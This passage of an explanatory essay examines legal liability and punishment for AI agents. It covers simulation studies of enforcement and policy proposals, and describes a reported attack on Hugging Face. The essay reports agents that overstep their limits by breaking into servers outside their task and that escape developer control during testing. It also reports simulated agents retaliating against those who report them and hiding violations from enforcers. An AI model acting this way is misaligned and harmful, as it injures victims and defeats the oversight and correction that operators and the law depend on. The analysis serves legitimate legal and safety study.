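Both outcomes follow from the design, and the researchers treated them as checks rather than discoveries. Because the cheating was scripted, the study shows what a dishonest host can do but not how often a model would choose to cheat. The study also didn't test an obvious form of sabotage. Any organisation can refuse to accept a harmless action or a true complaint from another, so the rule that stops one organisation from convicting its rivals could also let it obstruct them.

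Agents from the other two organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, though they suffered only about twice as many crimes on the second day. The researchers had expected the victims to give up on complaints that went nowhere. The victims did not retaliate against the host's agents more than they had under the honest host, and nobody proposed expelling any of the host's agents.

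One reason may be that the agents were told throughout, in their instructions, that the record would prove any reported crime. This was false under the dishonest host, but the agents may have trusted the instructions more than their own experience. They were all copies of one model that did not reason before acting, and they had only two game days to notice. Still, an operator should not count on agents like these to recognise a corrupt enforcer.

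### Reprisals and concealment

Even an honest enforcer may hear about few violations if reporting is dangerous. Offenders in the simulated town retaliated against agents that had reported them, though 25 of the 61 such crimes in Study 2 happened in a single run. An agent that reports a crime takes this risk, while everyone benefits from stopping the offender.

These attacks made up 10% to 14% of all the crimes, depending on the study and the kind of proof. An offender that chose victims at random would attack each of the other nine agents about 11% of the time, so some of these attacks might have happened anyway, and the totals don't show how much of the violence was revenge.

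Keeping accusers' names secret, as Ye and Steinhardt's platform did, removes the risk of revenge as long as the target can't guess who accused it. But secrecy also protects liars, since a target that doesn't know its accuser can't point out that the accuser is a competitor. A reliability score partly makes up for this, because the platform still knows who filed each report.

Penalties can also teach agents to hide violations rather than stop committing them. The number of upheld reports falls either way, so an enforcer can't use it to tell whether behaviour has improved. Ye and Steinhardt suggest making each agent review a randomly chosen agent every few rounds, so that agents nobody has accused would get at least some scrutiny.

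## Whether to punish the agent or the people behind it

When an enforcer can't be sure that a penalty will reach the right agent, or matter to it, penalizing the company behind the agent is often simpler. Most AI agents have a company behind them, and courts have fined companies for centuries. Many lawyers think the law should target only the company and the people in it.

### The case for sanctioning only people

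To fine an agent, the law would have to arrange things that people and companies already have. A company, for example, has a bank account, a registered name and managers who will remember the fine. A developer can also retrain a model, block an action or withdraw a product, whereas a fined agent can only change its behavior within the goals and limits it already has.

In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior argues that the leading developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that companies that host or deploy a model should share it if their choices contributed to the harm. She also thinks courts can decide fault without understanding how a model works, since a self-driving car running a red light, for example, may be enough to infer it.

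Another reason to concentrate on companies is that they might use their agents to avoid liability. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for errors in its AI search summaries and, according to *AI and Liability* (Schneier 2026), rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders warn that excusing companies in such cases would give them a reason to replace human lawyers and doctors with AI systems, because they would have to pay only for the humans' mistakes.

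A company's incentive to prevent harm by its agent depends on who pays for the damage. Suppose the agent has a 5% chance each year of causing $1 million of damage. If the company must pay, it expects to lose $50,000 a year. A $20,000 test that halves the risk would save it $25,000, so the test is worth buying. Now suppose the law treats the agent as the wrongdoer and lets victims claim only from a $100,000 fund that the company set up for it. The company then expects to lose $5,000 a year, and the test would save it only $2,500, so it won't buy the test.

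That is a good reason not to let an agent's liability replace its operator's. It doesn't rule out sanctioning the agent as well.

### Coherent but not justified

Abbott and Sarch concluded that criminal law could punish an AI system but advised against it. They asked whether punishment would do enough good, whether it would violate principles of justice, and whether something else would work better.

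Abbott and Sarch think punishing an AI could deter developers and owners and reassure victims. It is harder to explain how an AI could be guilty, because most crimes require a guilty mind. They suggest three answers. First, a court could attribute the developer's or user's state of mind to the AI, much as American courts attribute an employee's to a company. Second, a legislature could create offences that need no guilty mind. Such offences are usually unfair to people because they condemn the blameless, but Abbott and Sarch don't think a machine without feelings has the same claim to protection. Third, a court could infer something like intention from the system's behaviour.

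Attributing a human's state of mind to an AI doesn't help with hard AI crimes, where no human is culpable. One example is a program that buys class materials for Harvard students. After learning from students' online discussions of engineering projects, it orders radioactive material and has it sent to their housing, and some of them die. No human can be convicted, because the programmers took reasonable care and nobody could have foreseen the purchase.

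Abbott and Sarch still reject punishing the program because of their third question. Convicting an AI would require making it a legal person, at least one with duties, and they fear that rights would follow. In 1933 Justice Louis Brandeis warned that corporations with too many rights could come to dominate the state, and the US Supreme Court has since expanded corporate rights to include political speech and religious belief. A criminal trial might also lead people to see AI systems as responsible in the way a person is, and to trust them too much.

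They think smaller changes to the law would solve most of the problem. An adult who uses a five-year-old to deliver drugs is guilty of the crime, and so is someone who uses an AI in the same way. If thieves set a program to steal money and it unexpectedly knocks out a power grid, the law could hold them responsible for the outage, just as it can hold a burglar responsible when a victim dies of a heart attack.

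For hard AI crimes, Abbott and Sarch suggest that every AI system should have a Responsible Person. For a commercial product, this would be the manufacturer or supplier. Otherwise it would be the owner, or the developer if there is no owner, or the user if nobody can identify the developer. The Responsible Person would have a legal duty to supervise the system and would commit an offence by unreasonably failing to do so. In a company, the role would have to go to a senior executive, so that a junior employee could not take the blame.

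They also raise the possibility of fining Responsible Persons who did nothing wrong. This is hard to reconcile with their view that convicting a blameless developer would punish the innocent. A person who volunteers for the role may have accepted the risk, but someone who becomes responsible by default may never have agreed to the role or its risks.

Their conclusion also depended on how common hard AI crimes were. In 2019 they saw no evidence that such crimes were common, and they accepted that the balance might change as AI systems did more.

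### Legal persons need human officeholders

Shruti Rajagopalan has a different objection to making AI agents legal persons. In a 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, she argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding agents to account. For two thousand years the law has recognised nonhuman persons, including Roman associations, corporations, Hindu idols, Islamic charitable endowments and rivers. All of them act through human officeholders whom a court can find, question, prosecute and replace.

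An AI agent acts in the world without legal status, and there may be no human in the responsible role. If the law merely declared the agent a person, a court could name it in a case but would have nobody to summon, no money to collect and no way to make the agent stop.

Rajagopalan sorts agents by who is behind them. One company may both build and deploy the agent, or a known developer may supply it to a known deployer, or nobody may be able to identify either. She tests five legal doctrines on each kind:

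- agency law, which makes people answer for those who act on their behalf;
- product liability, for defective goods;
- enterprise liability, for the risks of running a business;
- negligence, for failing to take reasonable care;
- strict liability, which applies regardless of care.

All five fail when the developer and deployer are unknown, because each needs somebody to hold liable.

Her alternative borrows from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and road haulage companies. It has six layers: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, a traceable history and suspension. Together they are meant to ensure that every agent has a human who must answer for it.

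Rajagopalan's argument rules out bare personhood, but it is weaker against proposals such as the A-corp, which has registered owners and its own assets. The threat of suspension could also deter some agents directly, whoever is legally responsible for them.

### Making developers pay for unforeseen harm

Under negligence law, a company that took reasonable care owes nothing for harm that still occurs. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne questions whether this rule is adequate for AI agents if reasonable care can't remove the risk.

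Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants developers to pay for harm their AI causes, even if they were careful. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) explains that Weil puts advanced AI development in the same class as keeping wild animals. A zoo has to pay for harm done by an escaped tiger, even if the cage met every standard.

Strict liability can reduce harm that nobody foresaw. A developer that must pay for whatever goes wrong has more reason to test the agent for longer, give it fewer permissions or decide not to release it. These precautions can prevent even accidents that the developer hasn't imagined.

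However, a company can pay only what it has, and an AI catastrophe could cost far more. Weil would require more liability insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities and use punitive damages to cover risks that nobody can insure, according to a summary of his framework in a Harvard College talk announcement (2026).

Suppose careless testing gives a company a 10% chance each year of a $1 million accident and a 0.01% chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. On average, the catastrophe costs society $10 million a year. But a company worth $5 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss from the catastrophe is at most $500,000 a year. Weil would have courts charge the company for the remaining $9.5 million a year when a smaller accident exposes the risk. Such accidents happen about once in ten years, so each would carry punitive damages of $95 million.

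Courts would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If it were ten times less likely, the right charge would be $9.5 million, and expert witnesses could easily disagree by a factor of ten. But a rough charge may still be better than none, because after a real catastrophe the company would have too little left to pay. In October 2026, Weil proposed three legal changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks (*Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*).

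Slabe sympathises with Weil's proposal but thinks damages are not enough, because they transfer money without condemning anyone. Damages also require a victim who is willing to sue. After the attack in July, Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI but formed a partnership with it to repair the damage.

Slabe therefore proposes a new crime, modelled on a 2023 British law that punishes large organisations for failing to prevent fraud. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a threshold and that the company developed and deployed the system. Internal use would count as deployment. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions.

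A careful company would therefore owe damages under Weil's rule but avoid conviction under Slabe's. The two rules could apply together, so that victims receive damages in every case but only careless companies are convicted.

### When no person can be made to pay

Strict liability can deal with unforeseeable acts, but it still requires someone who can pay, and people who use agents for crime will often be hard to find. Abbott and Sarch cite an estimate that the chance of prosecution for a cyberattack in the United States is 0.05%, compared with 46% for a violent crime. By Becker's formula, deterring a $1,000 theft at 0.05% would take a fine of more than $2 million, which few thieves could pay.

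An operator may also be easy to find but have no money. The victim could then try to sue the developer, but a developer who released the model for anyone to download may be in another country, or may be a group of thousands of volunteers. Other agents have no owner.

Alexander and Caviola (2026) argue that legal status for advanced agents might help in such cases, because a judge could then cut off an agent's money or computing power. They admit that nobody yet knows whether this would influence an AI system.

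If an agent's operator can't be found, that is a reason to sanction the agent only if the agent is easier to reach. An operator who can hide their own identity can probably hide the agent's bank account too. The case for sanctioning the agent is stronger if it depends on services that can refuse it, or if it had to post a bond before it could trade.

### When to sanction both

The law often punishes an employee as well as the company. In *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment Given the Existence of Corporate Liability?* (1993), Polinsky and Shavell argued that the state adds a fine or prison because the worst a company can usually do to a careless employee is dismiss him, which may be too little to make him careful.

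This reason mostly doesn't apply to an AI agent. Its operator can cut its budget or delete it, and its developer can retrain it. A court could do little more. If the operator and developer can pay for the harm and have good reason to prevent it, a public sanction on the agent adds little. It adds more if the operator is poor, profits from the violation or can't see what the agent is doing.

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of causing $100,000 of harm, and a $2,500 test would lower this to 4%. An operator that can pay for all the harm saves an average of $6,000 in damages by testing, so it tests. An operator with only $40,000 to lose saves $2,400, which is less than the test costs, so it doesn't. Suppose a marketplace then threatens to suspend the agent, and the threat halves whatever risk remains.

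| Operator's assets | Expected harm, operator liable | Expected harm, agent also faces suspension |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 or more | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| $40,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |

The threat prevents $5,000 of harm if the operator is poor but $2,000 if it is rich. In either case, the threat is worth making only if it costs the marketplace less than the harm it prevents and the agent responds to it. The agent's liability should also leave the victim free to claim any remaining loss from the operator. Otherwise the operator could use the agent to avoid liability.

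Punishing both the agent and the people behind it is a very old idea. *Governing "Things"* (Wilson, 2024) quotes a law from the Book of Exodus under which an ox that kills someone must be stoned, but its owner goes free. If the owner knew that the ox had gored before and failed to keep it in, he is put to death too. Killing the ox removes the danger, and punishing the owner gives other owners a reason to be careful.

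Giving agents legal duties could also make it easier to sanction people, even if no agent ever paid a fine. O'Keefe points out that, under the American doctrine that makes employers answer for their employees, an employer is liable only if the employee committed a legal wrong. If an AI agent can't commit one, a court can't use this doctrine to hold the company liable for what the agent did.

Mihailis Diamantis would solve the same problem by treating an AI as a company's employee if the company controls and benefits from it. Slabe objects that the company's precautions would then not affect its guilt, and that a court would have to infer a guilty mind from a pattern of harmful acts. The offence Slabe proposes avoids both difficulties because it depends only on what the company did to prevent the harm.

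### The law in December 2026

American law does not recognise AI systems as persons, and some states have barred their judges from changing this. Idaho banned AI personhood in 2022, and North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have followed. Legislators in 12 states have introduced such bills since 2022. Alexander and Caviola report that some of the newer bills declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from owning property, holding corporate office or bearing responsibility for harm.

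The bans change little for now. They prevent a court from fining an agent that owns its own money, but they don't address whether an AI may run a company, so something like an A-corp might still be possible. Alexander and Caviola consider the bans premature. They accept that rights could help a rogue agent gather wealth and let companies avoid responsibility, but they would prefer narrower laws, such as a ban on AI voting.

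The European Union has focused on companies. It withdrew a proposed law on AI liability, but its new product liability rules let injured people claim compensation without proving fault, as Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD* explains. These rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to Agent Liability EU's *Who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake*.

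The White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that experts doubt whether existing law covers rogue agents. On 2 December, Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, still saw essential gaps, especially for model developers.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued two OpenAI entities over the attack on Hugging Face. He did not name any AI agent as a defendant. The suit tests how far existing law goes, relying on a law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, an old doctrine that protects rights shared by a whole community.

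In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" systems as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He argues that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. If he is right, the attack was not a hard AI crime. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. He alleges that it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

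Every such incident makes it harder for a developer to call the next one unforeseeable. Some criminal lawyers go further and argue that deploying an unpredictable agent is itself careless, even if nobody could have predicted the particular harm. Nerantzi and Sartor note the usual reply that society may accept some unpredictable harm for the sake of an agent's benefits.

California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. If it counted each misled user as a violation, a million of them would bring the total to $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices under a court order. The order could matter more than the money, because it would bind the company that designs the agents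 and runs the tests.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has found. The company said it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The court has not yet ruled.

A fine on OpenAI would fall mostly on its investors. In a suit over harm to ChatGPT users, the Florida Attorney General wants to hold the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. A judgment against him would fall on someone who makes the company's decisions.

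### The wish to punish

People often want a wrongdoer punished even if the punishment will deter nobody. *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), by the philosopher John Danaher, describes the problem this creates as machines take over more work and cause more of the harm that people suffer. Victims will look for someone who deserves punishment, but the machine doesn't deserve it, and neither do its makers if they took proper care. Danaher called this mismatch a retribution gap. He worried that the public might blame an innocent programmer or lose faith in the law, though he also thought the gap might give opponents of retribution a chance to make their case.

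Wilson collects historical cases of the same impulse. After a storm destroyed his bridge over the Hellespont, the Persian king Xerxes had the water whipped. In 1494 a French court tried a pig for killing a baby in its cradle, heard witnesses and had the pig hanged. As late as 1926, Kentucky electrocuted a German shepherd for the attempted murder of a child.

Geoffrey Goodwin and Adam Benforado studied the wish for retribution in *Judging the Goring Ox* (2015). They asked about animals because executing one shark doesn't deter other sharks. The greater the loss from an attack, the more people thought the animal deserved to die. People also thought it more fitting to kill the guilty animal than an almost identical animal of the same species. If they feel the same about AI agents, deleting a different copy of the model may not satisfy them.

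In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), Gabriel Lima and colleagues surveyed more than 3,500 people about AI and robots. Respondents wanted to punish automated agents, even though they did not think the agents had mental states. But they did not expect punishment to deter the agents or give them what they deserved, and they were unwilling to let the agents own the assets that would make fines possible.

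In *Revenge Against Robots* (2018), the legal scholar Christina Mulligan argues that people harmed by a robot may need revenge on the robot itself to feel satisfied, and she thinks the law should take this wish seriously. Abbott and Sarch see some merit in this, because a legal system that never condemns what most people consider blameworthy may lose their respect. But they compare punishing AI to satisfy angry people with giving in to a mob, and they worry that cruelty to lifelike machines might lead people to treat one another cruelly.

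The survey gives Mulligan only partial support. It found that people want to punish machines, but it did not show that doing so makes victims feel better. An apology, compensation or the conviction of a careless company might satisfy victims just as well, without treating a machine as if it were to blame.

### Whether blame requires understanding

The usual objection to blaming a machine is that blame makes sense only for someone who could have understood that the act was wrong and acted differently. Wilson traces this requirement to Kant's principle that "ought implies can". The same requirement is why criminal law excuses small children and people with severe mental illness, and why Nerantzi and Sartor set blame aside for their trading program.

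Abbott and Sarch reply that the law can use a less demanding idea of culpability. On the theory they use, people are culpable if their actions show too little regard for interests that the law protects. An AI system might do the same if it gives too little weight to information it has about people's safety. Abbott and Sarch are defining a legal category and don't claim that such a system is morally responsible.

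The objection is harder to apply to language models than to trading programs. A language model can explain why breaking into a company's servers is wrong, and most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack recognised that the break-in was outside their task. That may not amount to understanding. Philosophers have a similar dispute about psychopaths, who can recite moral rules without being moved by them, and some think they are not fully to blame.

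Whether an offender can understand why its act was wrong matters more for some aims of blame than for others. A court can tell a victim that someone wronged her, and tell the public that the conduct is unacceptable, whether or not the offender understands. But blame can't lead an offender to regret the act without that understanding.

### If an agent could suffer

If an AI system feels nothing, as Abbott and Sarch assume, no punishment can be cruel or unfair to it, and the rule against punishing people more than they deserve does not protect it. An enforcer could choose penalties purely for their effects, though excessive or mistaken ones would still hurt owners and customers. But punishing such a system would be pointless to someone who thinks wrongdoers deserve to suffer, because the system cannot suffer.

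Abbott and Sarch accept in a footnote that if AI systems could feel pleasure and pain, as many animals can, it would seem unfair to make one suffer greatly just to deter others. Alexander and Caviola report that some experts, including Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, think AI systems may already be conscious or may become so. They also point out that a legislature can't settle the matter by declaring AI non-sentient.

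The ability to suffer would not make an agent blameworthy. A dog feels pain but doesn't understand the criminal law, which is a reason to be gentle with it and to hold its owner responsible. If an agent could suffer but not understand the law, the case for sanctioning only people would be stronger. Only an agent that could both suffer and understand the law would be a plausible candidate for retribution, and it would also have a strong claim to a fair hearing and a proportionate penalty. Punishing a whole model would be especially hard to defend, since 10,000 instances might suffer for what one of them did.

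If two penalties deter equally well, an enforcer who is unsure whether agents can suffer should choose the one that would do less harm if they can. For example, suspending an agent and keeping its weights and memory is safer than deleting it, because the enforcer can restore the agent if the accusation proves false.
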